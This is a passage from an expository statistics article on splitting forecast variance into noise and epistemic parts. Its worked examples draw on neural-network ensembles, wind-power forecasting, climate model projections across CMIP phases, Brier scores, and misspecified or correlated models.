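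All three variances fell as the sample grew, including the one for the link function. Its share still rose from 4 to 19 percent, so the total must have fallen by about 80 percent or more. The choice of link function caused less error than before, but an analyst who looked only at the shares might conclude that it had become a bigger problem.

Dustin and Clarke describe the target as the number of successes in 30 trials. The binomial noise in such a count does not shrink as data accumulate, so the total variance should level off and the within-model share should approach 100 percent. But they report that the total becomes very small and that the within-model share seems to be approaching a low value by about 900 observations. That pattern fits a forecast of the probability of success, which has no noise term.

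Their revised manuscript repeats the superconductivity figures but leaves out the binomial experiment. The July 2025 journal version, which Dustin and Clarke wrote with Souparno Ghosh, keeps the aim of testing which terms are small enough to ignore.

The shares change because the terms shrink at different rates. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, under standard conditions the noise term settles at a constant and the term for the top level shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The term for a level in between can do either. Their example model can be pictured as exam scores, each the sum of the student's ability, the easiness of the exam and noise. Let ability and easiness each have a prior variance of 2, and let the noise variance be 1. If many students take the same two exams, the easiness of each exam becomes known almost exactly, but each student still has only two scores. The variance from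 a student's ability therefore approaches 1/(2 + 1/2) = 0.4, or 29 percent of a total of 1.4. Lowering this limit would require more exams rather than more students.

### Neural networks that output a mean and a variance

An ordinary neural network for regression outputs one number, its forecast. To estimate the split, researchers add a second output for the variance of the outcome at each input. They train an ensemble of these networks on the same data, each from different random starting weights. For each input, the average of the networks' variances estimates the noise term, and the variance of their forecasts estimates the epistemic part. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) credits Depeweg and colleagues (2018) with working out this use of the law of total variance for models with hidden variables.

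Each network supplies its own mean and variance, so there is no need to simulate outcomes, and the bias from too few runs does not arise. Having few networks still causes error. The usual formula estimates the epistemic part by dividing the sum of squared deviations of the means by the number of networks. With five networks that represent a wider class, this estimate is 20 percent too small on average, and its relative SD is again about 70 percent if the means are normally distributed.

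Disagreement among networks trained on the same data also reflects only some of the epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) distinguishes variability due to training, variability due to the particular data set, and model bias, which would remain even with unlimited data and perfect training. Using different starting weights shows the first. Resampling the data, as Dustin and Clarke do, would help to show the second. A bias that all the networks share does not appear in their disagreement.

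Chen and Yu (2026), in *Decomposing and Assessing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Wind Power Forecasting*, measured these errors on simulated data for which they knew the true curve and the true noise. They compared an ensemble of five networks with two methods that draw 30 networks from one trained model. Bayes by Backprop learns a probability distribution for every weight in the network, and DropConnect switches off random connections. The true noise variance averaged 3.09:

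| Method | Observations | Estimated noise | Variance of the networks' means | Squared error of the mean forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop | 100 | 11.10 | 0.44 | 8.88 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 1,000 | 3.27 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| DropConnect | 100 | 3.50 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| DropConnect | 1,000 | 3.62 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Ensemble | 100 | 3.33 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Ensemble | 1,000 | 3.19 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

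The squared error in the last column measures the distance from the true curve, so it excludes noise. With 100 observations, the networks from Bayes by Backprop all missed the height of the curve's last peak. Observations near that peak were therefore far from the forecast, and the gap raised the networks' estimates of the noise. Bayes by Backprop had the lowest disagreement of the three methods and by far the largest error, about 20 times its estimate of the epistemic part.

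Disagreement was also a poor guide outside the range of the training data. Chen and Yu trained the networks on inputs from 0 to 10 and tested them on inputs from 10 to 15. The networks disagreed more there than inside the range, but still far too little, and their 90 percent intervals contained only 30 to 35 percent of the outcomes.

### Signal or noise

Too little data made the noise estimate too high for Bayes by Backprop and probably too low for the superconductors. Both errors are possible because a network that outputs a mean and a variance can fit an observation either by moving the mean towards it or by raising the variance.

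The usual training objective does not settle the choice. For an observation with residual r and predicted variance v, the network minimises

½ (r²/v + log v)

For a given residual r, the best variance is v = r², which gives a score of ½ (1 + log r²). This score falls without limit as r approaches zero, so a network flexible enough to pass through an observation can keep improving it by predicting less and less noise there.

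Modellers usually prevent this with regularisation, a penalty on complicated functions. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression*, varied the overall strength of the penalty and the share of it applied to the mean rather than the variance. If the mean has almost no penalty, it passes through nearly every observation and the estimated noise vanishes. If most of the penalty is on the mean, the forecast becomes flat and the network treats real patterns as noise. If outcomes have a variance of 20, of which 16 comes from the inputs and 4 is noise, the network would estimate the noise variance at about 0 in the first case and about 20 in the second.

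In a fairly narrow range of settings between these extremes, the mean follows the main pattern and the variance reflects the remaining scatter. Wong-Toi and colleagues found that the change from one extreme to the other can be abrupt, and that repeated runs with the same settings can differ substantially. They also proved that penalising only one of the two functions still leaves the objective without a minimum. Their analysis reduces the search for good settings from two dimensions to one, but the noise estimate still depends on the modeller's choice of settings as well as on the data.

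The weight of each observation in training has a similar effect. Under the usual objective, the pull of an observation on the mean is r/v, so an observation with a high predicted variance has little influence. If the network fits a region badly at first, it raises the variance there, and the observations in that region then do less to correct the mean. Chen and Yu compared this objective with a modified one that partly removes the dependence on v. With 500 observations, the modification cut the typical error of the ensemble's noise estimate from 3.7 to 0.6. Going from partial to complete removal doubled the disagreement between the networks, from 0.048 to 0.096, but barely changed the quality of the forecasts. A modeller therefore could not have used forecast scores to choose between the two estimates of the epistemic part.

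### Approximate posteriors

The exact posterior distribution of a neural network's weights is too complicated to compute, so every practical method replaces it with something simpler. In Chen and Yu's experiment with 1,000 observations, the three methods' scores for the whole predictive distribution were within 1 percent of each other, but DropConnect's estimate of the epistemic part was four times the ensemble's. The noise term made up most of the variance, so even a large error in the epistemic part hardly affected the forecast.

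Bayes by Backprop is a form of variational inference, which picks the closest match to the posterior from a family of simple distributions. In its usual form it treats all the weights as independent, an assumption known as mean-field. A case with two parameters shows what this does to the parameter term. Suppose that the exact posterior is normal, that each parameter has a variance of 1, and that their correlation is 0.9. The closest mean-field distribution, by the measure that variational inference normally uses, gives each parameter a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The effect on the forecast depends on how the parameters enter it:

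| Mean forecast | Exact parameter term | Mean-field parameter term |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the parameters | 2 + 1.8 = 3.8 | 0.38 |
| Difference of the parameters | 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 | 0.38 |

The approximation gives a parameter term that is a tenth of the correct value for the sum and almost double the correct value for the difference. In a regression, the forecast weights the parameters differently at different inputs, so the same approximation can make the parameter term too small at one input and too large at another. Taking more draws from the approximate posterior would not correct this, because the estimate would still converge to the wrong value.

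Some models do not give access to their parameters. For these, *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) proves an upper bound on the noise part, using entropy instead of variance. The method conditions the forecast on additional data rather than on the parameters. The remaining uncertainty includes all the noise and possibly some uncertainty about the parameters.

The same reasoning works for variance in the flour example. After nine bags, the predictive variance is 4.4. A forecaster who cannot inspect the parameters could simulate another 90 bags from the predictive distribution, add them to the data and recompute the variance. The result would be 4.04, so the noise term is at most 4.04 and the parameter term is at least 4.4 − 4.04 = 0.36. The true values are 4 and 0.4.

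## How much a forecast could be improved

An analyst can use the estimated terms to judge how much the forecast could improve. The law of total variance holds for any random variable, so V can also be the result of research not yet done.

### The expected gain from new evidence

Let B be a piece of evidence that the forecaster might obtain, such as a measurement or a test of the models. Before B arrives, the expected squared error of the best forecast is Var(Y). Afterwards the forecaster moves the forecast to E[Y|B], and the expected squared error becomes Var(Y|B). With V = B, the law gives the average improvement:

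Var(Y) − E[Var(Y|B)] = Var(E[Y|B])

The right-hand side is the average squared distance between the new forecast and the old one. Evidence that cannot change the mean forecast therefore gives no expected gain.

Often B bears on Y only through another quantity V, so that B would add nothing if V were already known. For example, weighing more bags of flour does not help to predict the next one once the machine's mean weight is known. In such cases E[Y|B] is the average of E[Y|V] over the values of V that are still possible, and applying the law to E[Y|V] gives

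Var(E[Y|V]) = Var(E[Y|B]) + E[Var(E[Y|V] | B)]

The last term cannot be negative, so the gain from B is at most Var(E[Y|V]). Decision theorists call the expected gain from learning a quantity exactly the "value of perfect information". If the penalty is the squared error, this value for V is Var(E[Y|V]), which is V's term when V comes first in the split.

In the flour example, learning the mean weight exactly would reduce the forecast's expected squared error by 4 squared grams, and weighing nine bags would reduce it by 3.6. Imperfect evidence does not always achieve so much of the possible reduction. The two equally weighted models that forecast 10 and 16 have a between-model term of 9, so a perfect test of the models would reduce the expected squared error by 9. A test that picks the right model four times out of five would give the model it picks a weight of 0.8 and the other 0.2, making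 the mean forecast 11.2 or 14.8. Both are 1.8 away from the original 13, so this test would reduce the expected squared error by 1.8² = 3.24, which is 36 percent of the reduction from a perfect test.

### What the oil forecast could have gained

In Draper's forecast of the 1986 oil price, the scenario term is 354 out of a variance of 895. Learning the scenario would therefore lower the expected variance to 541, and learning the model as well would lower it to 178. To express these gains in dollars, one takes the square root of the expected squared error, known as the root-mean-square error:

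| What the forecaster learns | Expected variance | Root-mean-square error | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 895 | $29.9 | |
| The scenario | 541 | $23.3 | 22% |
| The scenario and the model | 178 | $13.3 | 55% |
| The model only | at least 713 | at least $26.7 | at most 11% |

The scenario accounts for 40 percent of the variance, but learning the scenario would reduce the typical error by only about 22.5 percent. In general, removing a share s of the variance reduces the typical error by a smaller share, 1 − √(1 − s), which is about half of s when s is small. Halving the error requires removing three quarters of the variance.

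The last row uses the models' term from the split that takes the models first, and that term is at most 182. The 363 in Draper's split is how much learning the right model would reduce the expected error for someone who already knew the scenario. Nobody knew the scenario in 1980, so research into the models alone could have reduced the expected error by at most 11 percent.

These figures are averages over what the forecaster might find out, and a particular finding can widen the forecast. If the forecaster learned that scenario 9, the more extreme of the two OPEC scenarios, would occur, the variance would rise from 895 to about 5,700 and the SD from $30 to $75, because the models disagree so much about that scenario. Scenario 7, the other OPEC scenario, would raise the variance to about 2,500. The remaining ten scenarios, which have a combined probability of 0.92, would lower the variance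 to about 230 on average.

The news about scenario 9 would still be useful, because it would move the mean forecast from $46 to $121. A forecaster who heard it and kept the forecast at $46 would have an expected squared error of about 11,300, twice the variance of the revised forecast.

### Noise depends on the inputs

Learning the scenario, the model and its parameters would leave only the noise term. This term is a lower limit on forecast error only for a given set of inputs, so a forecast that uses different inputs could have a smaller error.

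Suppose that half of a clinic's patients carry a gene variant that affects a blood test. The results average 4 in patients with the variant and 0 in the others, with a variance of 1 within each group. A model without the gene as an input treats the patients as one population with a mean of 2 and a noise variance of 1 + 2² = 5. With data on enough patients, the parameter term is almost zero, so the split attributes almost all the variance to noise. Yet recording the gene and including it in the model would cut the noise variance from 5 to 1 and the root-mean-square error from 2.2 to 1.

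This is consistent with the limit on the value of evidence, which applies to evidence that bears on the outcome only through V, here the model and its parameters. A patient's gene bears directly on that patient's result, so the limit does not cover it. More results from other patients would show two peaks and so suggest a hidden group, but they would not show which group the next patient belongs to.

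An imperfect input also improves the forecast. If a quick test identifies the variant correctly nine times out of ten in both groups, the forecasts become 3.6 and 0.4. Their variance is 1.6² = 2.56, so the noise variance falls from 5 to 2.44.

In their study of wind-power forecasting, Chen and Yu prove a result for each kind of information. Their first result is that evidence about the model lowers the epistemic part on average, if it bears on the outcome only through the model. For squared error the expected reduction is Var(E[Y|B]), as above, and the expected noise term stays the same. Their second result concerns an additional input Z that the forecaster can use alongside the existing inputs X. It lowers the true noise variance by

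E[Var(E[Y|X, Z] | X)]

on average. In the clinic there are no existing inputs, Z is the gene, and the formula gives the reduction of 4.

The second result was checked on simulated data in which the outcome was X sin X + XZ plus a little noise. Z was random, with a mean of zero and an SD of 0.3. The true noise variance is 0.09 when Z is an input, but averages 3.09 when it is left out, because its effect then counts as noise. Trained on the same 500 cases each time, an ensemble of five networks estimated 3.32 without Z and 0.089 with it. The other two methods also gave much lower estimates with Z, but at 0.24 and 0.53 these were still well above the true value.

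### A wind turbine

Chen and Yu then used measurements taken every ten minutes at a working turbine during 2018. They trained on roughly the first 80 percent of the year and tested on the last 10 percent. Some networks received only the turbine's recent power output, while others also received wind speeds, including the one at the moment of the prediction. The table shows the results for the ensemble. Power is scaled so that 3,600 kilowatts equals 1, and the two variances are in thousandths of that unit squared.

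| Training records | Inputs | Estimated noise | Variance of the networks' means | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Power over 100 minutes | 3.11 | 0.12 | 200 kW |
| All | Power over 6 hours | 3.11 | 0.17 | 201 kW |
| All | Power over 100 minutes, wind speed | 1.16 | 0.08 | 99 kW |
| 10 percent | Power over 100 minutes, wind speed | 0.49 | 0.13 | 111 kW |

A longer history of power output made no difference, but adding wind speed cut the estimated noise by 63 percent and halved the error with one method. With the other two methods, it cut the estimated noise by 48 and 59 percent. Cases with wind speeds between 6 and 12 metres per second, where a small change in wind makes a large difference to output, made up 38 percent of the test data but accounted for 82 to 88 percent of the reduction in squared error, depending on the method.

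A real forecast made ten minutes ahead would have to rely on a prediction of the wind. If that prediction helps only by indicating the future wind speed, its expected gain cannot exceed that from the measured wind speed. The measured speed also did not explain why the turbine sometimes produced nothing in winds of 10 to 15 metres per second, which usually mean high output. All three methods generally estimated more noise in those cases. If shutdowns were the cause, a schedule of planned shutdowns would also be a useful input.

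Increasing the training records from 10 percent to the full set reduced the disagreement between the networks, as the first result implies for an exact Bayesian forecaster. But the estimated noise more than doubled, whereas such a forecaster would expect no change on average. With few records, the networks had fitted the training data too closely and underestimated the scatter around their forecasts. Chen and Yu compared networks after equal amounts of training and confirmed that the extra records caused the rise.

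The small ensemble's estimates would also have misled anyone who used them to decide whether to collect more records. The networks' means had a variance of 0.13, so better knowledge of the model should have reduced the mean squared error by at most that much. But the error fell by 0.19, from 0.95 to 0.75. As in the simulated examples, the networks shared errors that the variance of their means did not include.

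Disagreement can also shrink without new evidence. Chen and Yu trained the Bayes by Backprop network on 10 percent of the records for up to four times as long. The disagreement between its sampled networks fell to about a fiftieth of its earlier value, but the share of outcomes inside the 90 percent intervals also fell, from 95 percent to 86 percent.

### What research can and cannot settle

The value of perfect information about V is useful for planning only if someone could obtain that information. More records can determine a turbine's power curve, and an instrument can measure the wind speed. But no research can establish how much carbon dioxide the world will emit in 2070, because that depends on decisions people have not made yet. The forecaster can only wait for those decisions or try to influence them.

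This distinction does not match the one between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Scenario uncertainty is epistemic in the sense used here, but *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6* (Lehner, Deser and colleagues, 2020) calls it irreducible from the point of view of climate science. Conversely, a new measurement removes part of the noise. For a government choosing an emissions policy, the differences between scenarios are partly the effects of its own choice, so adding them to the variance of a forecast would hide information the government needs.

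Engineers deciding where to spend a research budget can leave out the variance that research cannot reduce. In a chapter of *Linking Models and Experiments, Volume 2*, McFarland and Riha consider forecasts of whether a structure will fail. More testing does not reduce the variation in material strength from one specimen to the next, so they split the variance of the estimated probability of failure instead of the variance of the outcome. This variance comes from things the engineers could study further, such as the mean strength of the material or the accuracy of the mechanical model.

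They also recommend treating all the parameters that describe one input as a single level. Testing more specimens improves the estimates of both the mean and the variance of strength, so separate terms for the two would not correspond to separate decisions. The same advice would suit the groundwater trees, where one new borehole might provide information about several levels.

### Climate projections by lead time

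Climate scientists have used the split more than anyone else to ask what research could achieve. *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions* (Hawkins and Sutton, 2009) is the best-known example. It uses temperature projections from 15 climate models, each run once under each of three emissions scenarios. The runs came from the third phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which modelling centres around the world run their models under the same conditions.

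Hawkins and Sutton fitted a smooth curve to each run from 1950 to 2099 and used it as the model's forecast. The scatter of each run around its curve measured internal variability, the natural fluctuations of the climate, which corresponds to the noise term. The between-model term was the variance between the models' curves within a scenario, and the scenario term was the variance between the scenarios' average curves. This is Draper's three-term formula with equal probabilities for the scenarios. Hawkins and Sutton also gave a little more weight to models that had reproduced recent warming.

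The main source of uncertainty in ten-year average temperatures changes with the lead time:

- For the first decade, internal variability accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variance in most regions.
- For the fourth decade, disagreement between models is the largest part almost everywhere, with more than 70 percent at high latitudes.
- For the ninth decade, scenarios are the largest part over much of the globe, but models still are at high latitudes.

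Scenarios matter little for about the first 30 years, because emissions take time to diverge and the climate takes time to respond. Hawkins and Sutton concluded that progress in climate science could reduce most of the uncertainty about the next few decades. They calculated that cutting internal variability by 20 percent would lower the total uncertainty for the first decade by 8 to 12 percent. These are percentages of variance, so the typical error would fall by only 4 to 6 percent.

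Starting the models from measurements of today's oceans could reduce the uncertainty from internal variability. The models in this study started from arbitrary states of the weather and oceans. Hawkins and Sutton cite an experiment by Smith and colleagues (2007) in which using such measurements halved the error variance of a model's global temperature forecasts for the first decade. Hawkins and Sutton assume that the benefit disappears after 20 years, because chaos makes the fluctuations unpredictable. Beyond that point, internal variability sets what *The role of internal variability in global climate projections of extreme events* (2022) calls a hard limit, like the limit on how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather. Deser, Lehner and colleagues find in *Insights from earth system model initial-condition large ensembles and future prospects* that this limit matters most for single regions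 and decades.

### Noise that looks like disagreement

Hawkins and Sutton had only one run of each model, so they could not be sure that their smooth curves contained only each model's response to emissions. A slow natural fluctuation can bend a curve, and the method then counts the bend as disagreement between models. This is the same error that arises from too few simulations per model, and here it makes noise look like uncertainty that better models could remove.

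Lehner and colleagues measured the error in Hawkins and Sutton's method using seven climate models, each run between 16 and 100 times from slightly different starting points. They treated each run of a single model as if it came from a different model, so the between-model variance should have been zero. Around 2020, the method still attributed about 10 percent of the variance in global temperature to disagreement between models. For the British Isles, the error peaked at 10 to 50 percent, depending on the model. Hawkins and Sutton's global results are therefore fairly reliable, but their method can overstate how much of a regional forecast's uncertainty comes from the models.

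Some recent studies still cannot separate internal variability from differences between models. *Uncertainty in wind and solar projections* (2026) splits the variance of renewable-energy projections from the kind of model chain used for Europe, in which a regional model adds detail to a global one. It uses 31 combinations of global and regional models, each run only once, so the shares of variance assigned to the global and regional models still include some internal variability. *Capturing Aleatoric Uncertainty in Climate Models* (2026) cites evidence that internal variability can account for at least half of the spread between models, and proposes a statistical method for separating it from the models' average behaviour.

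The noise term can also change over time and between scenarios, although Hawkins and Sutton kept it constant. Coquereau, Sévellec and colleagues (2026), in *Past, present, and future variability of Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, studied the system of currents that carries heat northwards through the Atlantic. They used ten models, each with 3 to 40 runs, and three scenarios. As the currents weaken, their internal variability also falls, and it is smaller in scenarios with higher emissions.

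Disagreement between models is the main source of uncertainty about these currents from 1850 to 2100. The difference between scenarios stays small until about 2050 and then grows quickly. Better models would therefore improve late-century forecasts of these currents more than forecasts of temperature in most regions, where scenarios matter most by then.

Researchers cannot tell from a large between-model term alone which part of the models to improve. In *Quantifying global and regional contributions to climate change projection uncertainty*, a 2026 preprint, Bintanja and colleagues divide both the between-model term and the scenario term into global and regional parts. They conclude that, for northern Europe, models' disagreement about global warming contributes more at every lead time than their disagreement about the region. A referee pointed out that their graph seems to show this only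 after about 2035. Another suggested that some of the regional part may arise because the models reach the same global temperature in different years, so the oceans have had different amounts of time to respond.

### Whether the models have come closer together

If climate research has been reducing model uncertainty, newer models should agree more closely. Lehner and colleagues compared 28 models from the fifth phase of CMIP with 21 from the sixth. The table shows each source's share of the variance in ten-year averages of global mean temperature. The shares for internal variability are 100% minus the other two.

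| Decade | CMIP phase | Internal variability | Models | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2024 | 5 | 55% | 14% | 31% |
| 2015–2024 | 6 | 58% | 40% | 2% |
| 2045–2054 | 5 | 9% | 26% | 65% |
| 2045–2054 | 6 | 9% | 65% | 26% |
| 2085–2094 | 5 | 2% | 24% | 74% |
| 2085–2094 | 6 | 1% | 45% | 54% |

The models' share is larger in phase 6 than in phase 5 in every decade. For 2045–2054, removing all disagreement between models at a place with these average shares would reduce the typical error by 14 percent according to phase 5 and by 41 percent according to phase 6. Some of the difference arises because the phase 5 scenarios diverge from 2005 and the phase 6 scenarios only from 2014, so the phase 6 scenarios have had less time to separate by any given decade.

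But the newer models' global temperature projections also have a wider spread in absolute terms. Several of these models warm more in response to greenhouse gases than any of the older ones. When Lehner and colleagues compared projections at the same level of global warming, the uncertainty in global rainfall was almost the same in the two phases. Temperature projections for the British Isles still varied slightly more among the newer models.

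Evidence reduces variance on average when a forecaster updates the probabilities of a fixed list of hypotheses. A new generation of models changes the list, so the spread can widen. The new models may include processes that the old ones left out, and Hawkins and Sutton warned that better understanding of the carbon cycle, for example, might increase the uncertainty. In that case, the earlier spread was too narrow because it omitted uncertainty that already existed.

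Lehner and colleagues also came closer to updating on evidence, by giving more weight to models that matched the global warming observed between 1981 and 2014. In both phases, models that warmed faster over that period tended to project more warming over the century, with a correlation of 0.53 in phase 5 and 0.79 in phase 6. Although the models themselves did not converge from one phase to the next, the weighting reduced the disagreement between their forecasts, by more in phase 6, and brought the two phases closer together.

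It is too early to tell whether phase 7 will differ. According to Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (2026), the first model runs took place in spring 2026, with initial results due later in the year. The system for publishing the data was not ready until June (CMIP IPO, *CMIP7 Updates for modelling groups*, 2026).

The highest scenario now leads to 3.3°C of warming by 2100, compared with 4.6°C in the previous set, according to IntelliNews' *Climate modellers cut the worst case for the first time* (2026). If the lowest scenario led to 1.5°C in both sets, the range would shrink from 3.1 to 1.8 degrees. If the scenarios also kept the same relative spacing, the scenario term would fall by about two thirds, because variance would be proportional to the square of the range. The models' share of the variance would then rise even if the models disagreed as much as before. Their disagreement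 still matters for the worst outcomes. Warming under the new high scenario could exceed 4°C by 2100 because the climate's response is uncertain, according to IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*.

### Probability forecasts and the Brier score

The same result applies to forecasts of yes-or-no events such as rain. If Y is 1 when it rains and 0 when it does not, and it rains on a proportion r of days, the variance of Y is r(1 − r). Weather forecasters often measure the accuracy of an announced probability q with the Brier score, which is the average of (q − Y)², so a lower score is better.

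Suppose the forecaster is calibrated, so that it rains on 60 percent of the days with a forecast of 60 percent, and similarly for every other forecast. The mean of Y given q is then q, and its variance is q(1 − q). With V = q, the law gives

r(1 − r) = Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)]

The last term is the expected Brier score. The variance of the forecasts, Var(q), is called the resolution. It measures how well the forecaster separates wet days from dry ones, and it equals the gain from all the information behind the forecasts.

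For example, suppose it rains on 30 percent of days. A forecaster who always says 30 percent is calibrated but has a resolution of zero, so the score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Another calibrated forecaster says 60 percent on two days out of five and 10 percent on the rest. Those forecasts also average 30 percent, but their resolution is 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.06, so the score is 0.21 − 0.06 = 0.15.

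If the second forecaster said 80 percent on the wetter days, when it rains only 60 percent of the time, the score would be worse by 0.4 × 0.2² = 0.016. The forecaster could remove this error by comparing past forecasts with outcomes, without any new information about the weather. Improving on 0.15 would require information that further separates the days by their chance of rain.

If a forecaster learned the true probability p of a single event, the expected Brier score would fall by Var(p), the parameter term in the split of the variance. The two forecasters in the earlier example both announced a probability of one half, but learning p would lower the expected score by a third for the one with the flat belief and by only half a percent for the one with the belief Beta(100,100).

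The Challenger analysis is closer to the first case. Under Draper's six models, enough test firings at 31°F to establish p would have lowered the expected Brier score for a single joint from 0.107 to 0.060.

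## When noise and model disagreement are mislabelled

The split of the forecast for a single O-ring joint counts 0.060 of the variance as noise. Researchers disagree about what such a figure describes. Its accuracy also depends on the models used. If they are all wrong in the same way, part of what the forecaster doesn't know is counted as noise or left out entirely.

### Three views of noise

On one view, noise is "a characteristic of the data-generating process", as Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) put it in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*. Every set of inputs has a true probability distribution of outcomes, and noise is the loss that a forecaster should expect even when forecasting that distribution. An estimate of noise can therefore be right or wrong on this view. Chen and Yu set the noise in their simulated data themselves, so they could show that Bayes by Backprop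 overestimated it. Outside a simulation, nobody knows the true distribution, and it depends on which inputs are recorded, as it did when the clinic recorded a gene.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen hold that noise is relative to a model, because the modeller decides which variables to include and which to treat as random. For example, the strength of a building's concrete counts as noise before construction, because it varies from batch to batch in a way the engineer cannot predict. Once the building stands, the strength is fixed and a core sample would reveal it, so the same uncertainty is epistemic.

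They still think the distinction matters, because parts of a structure that depend on the same unknown quantity tend to fail together. Suppose a main cable and its back-up each have a 10 percent chance of failing. If that chance comes entirely from independent noise, both fail 1 percent of the time. If it comes from doubt about a strength formula, and the true chance for both cables is equally likely to be 0 or 20 percent, both fail 2 percent of the time.

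For a subjective Bayesian such as Bruno de Finetti, every probability describes somebody's beliefs, so all uncertainty is ignorance. How a coin lands follows from how it was thrown, and the thrower simply doesn't know enough to work it out. De Finetti's theorem explains how the split can arise anyway. Suppose a forecaster regards an endless series of yes-or-no outcomes as exchangeable, meaning that the probability of any run of results depends on the number of successes and not on their order. The forecaster's beliefs are then the same as if the outcomes were independent given some unknown probability p. For any two of the outcomes, each with an announced probability q,

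Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = E[p²] − q² = Var(p)

The parameter term is therefore the covariance between two outcomes, and a forecaster can state it without believing that p exists. Under the flat belief from the earlier example, the probability of two successes in a row is 1/3, so the covariance is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, which is the parameter term in that table. The series has to be endless for the covariance to be interpreted this way. Two draws without replacement from a bag with one red and one white ball are exchangeable, but their covariance is −1/4, and a variance cannot be negative.

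People who hold different views of noise but agree on the joint probabilities will agree on how strongly repeated outcomes are correlated and on how much a particular observation should reduce the variance. They may still disagree about whether any forecast could have a variance below the noise term.

Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that dividing uncertainty into reducible and irreducible parts requires a penalty for errors, a method of learning from data, and a policy for gathering more data. With these, the division works for any learning method, Bayesian or not. The usual noise term is then only an estimate of the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data. In their examples, this estimate could be poor when there were few data, even though the models were correct and the updating was exact.

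### Ignorance counted as noise

If the model is wrong, the estimate can be poor no matter how much data there is. Suppose y = x² with no noise, and a forecaster observes y equally often at x = −1, 0 and 1. The best-fitting straight line is flat at the average, 2/3. It misses by 1/3, −2/3 and 1/3, so the residual variance is (1/9 + 4/9 + 1/9)/3 = 2/9.

A forecaster who assumes a straight line plus random scatter will take the 2/9 for noise. With n observations, uncertainty about the line's height and slope adds about (2/9)(1 + 3x²/2)/n, which soon becomes negligible. With 300 observations, the forecasts are:

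| x | True y | Mean forecast | Noise term | Parameter term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.005 |

The split attributes at least about 98 percent of the variance to noise, although there is no noise. At x = 2 the forecast is wrong by 3.33, seven times the forecaster's reported SD.

A routine check would not reveal the problem, because new observations at the same three points have an average squared error of 2/9, exactly as the forecaster expects. Repeated observations at any one point are always identical, which shows that the noise is zero, but few real data sets contain enough exact repeats for this comparison.

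Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, describe the same effect in neural networks that output a mean and a variance. The variance these networks learn includes the squared error of the mean as well as the noise. They trained an ensemble on a simulated curve that oscillates rapidly with almost no noise on the left, and is smooth but very noisy on the right. Regularisation kept the networks from following the oscillations, so the ensemble's noise estimate on the left was far too high. Its estimate of epistemic uncertainty there was low because the networks all made similar errors.

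They also measured how much of the variation between possible forecasts an ensemble captures. For comparison, they drew 20 data sets from the simulated process and trained ten networks on each from different random starts. An ordinary ensemble uses one data set, so it showed only the variation due to the random starts. The other methods they tried, including one that resampled the data, also gave epistemic estimates below the full variation.

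Networks can also agree because they have all learned the same average answer. Young constructs a problem in which a hidden switch sets the probability of an event to 0.1 or 0.9, with equal chances, and the data contain no information about the switch. The variance of the outcome is 0.25, of which 0.09 is noise and 0.16 comes from not knowing the switch's position. The best single answer is 0.5, so networks trained on many such problems all converge on it. Their disagreement vanishes, and the split attributes the whole 0.25 to noise. In Young's experiment, which measured disagreement with entropy, the estimate from eight networks fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035, while the correct value stayed at 0.368.

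### Agreement that comes from shared errors

Forecasters often take agreement between models as a sign that the models are right. Let m be the true mean of the outcome. For any weights,

Σᵢ wᵢ(μᵢ − m)² = Σᵢ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ̄)² + (μ̄ − m)²

The average squared error of the individual models equals the between-model term plus the squared error of the combined forecast. So if the models' average squared error is fixed, less disagreement between them means a worse combined forecast.

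Suppose that each of ten equally weighted models has an error with a variance of 10, made up of a part that all the models share and a part of its own:

| Shared variance | Own variance | Expected between-model term | Expected squared error of the combined forecast, without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 4 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 9.1 |

In the last row the models nearly agree, and the combined forecast is hardly better than any one of them. Adding more models of the same kind would not help much, because averaging does not reduce the error they share.

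Climate modelling centres borrow each other's code, and many models use the same approximations for processes too small to simulate, such as clouds. *Climate model genealogy* (Masson and Knutti, 2011) grouped models by the similarity of their output and found that those from the same centre, or with the same atmospheric component, tended to group together. *On the Effective Number of Climate Models* (Pennell and Reichler, 2011) estimated that 24 models contained about as much information as 7.5 to 9 independent models would. The between-model terms in the climate projections of the last section therefore measure how much these related models differ, which may be less than how wrong they are.

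Statisticians call a list of models M-closed if it contains the true model and M-open if it does not. Under standard conditions, the true model in an M-closed list ends up with all the weight, so the between-model term goes to zero and the forecast becomes as good as it can be. The term usually goes to zero with an M-open list too, because the weight collects on the model closest to the data, as it did in the earlier comparison with stacking. A forecaster therefore cannot tell from a between-model term near zero whether the list contains the true model.

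The parabola is another example. If the forecaster adds a second model, in which y is constant, both models end up forecasting 2/3 everywhere. They agree as closely at x = 2 as at x = 0.

Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, point out that disagreement among the models in an ensemble cannot reflect ignorance about models the ensemble leaves out. They trained five networks to classify CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then mixed in photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the classes. The networks did not disagree systematically more about the house numbers than about the CIFAR-10 photographs. Total uncertainty tended to be higher for the house numbers, but it was equally high for many CIFAR-10 photographs, so a system that rejected uncertain images would have rejected those too.

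### Disagreement among economists

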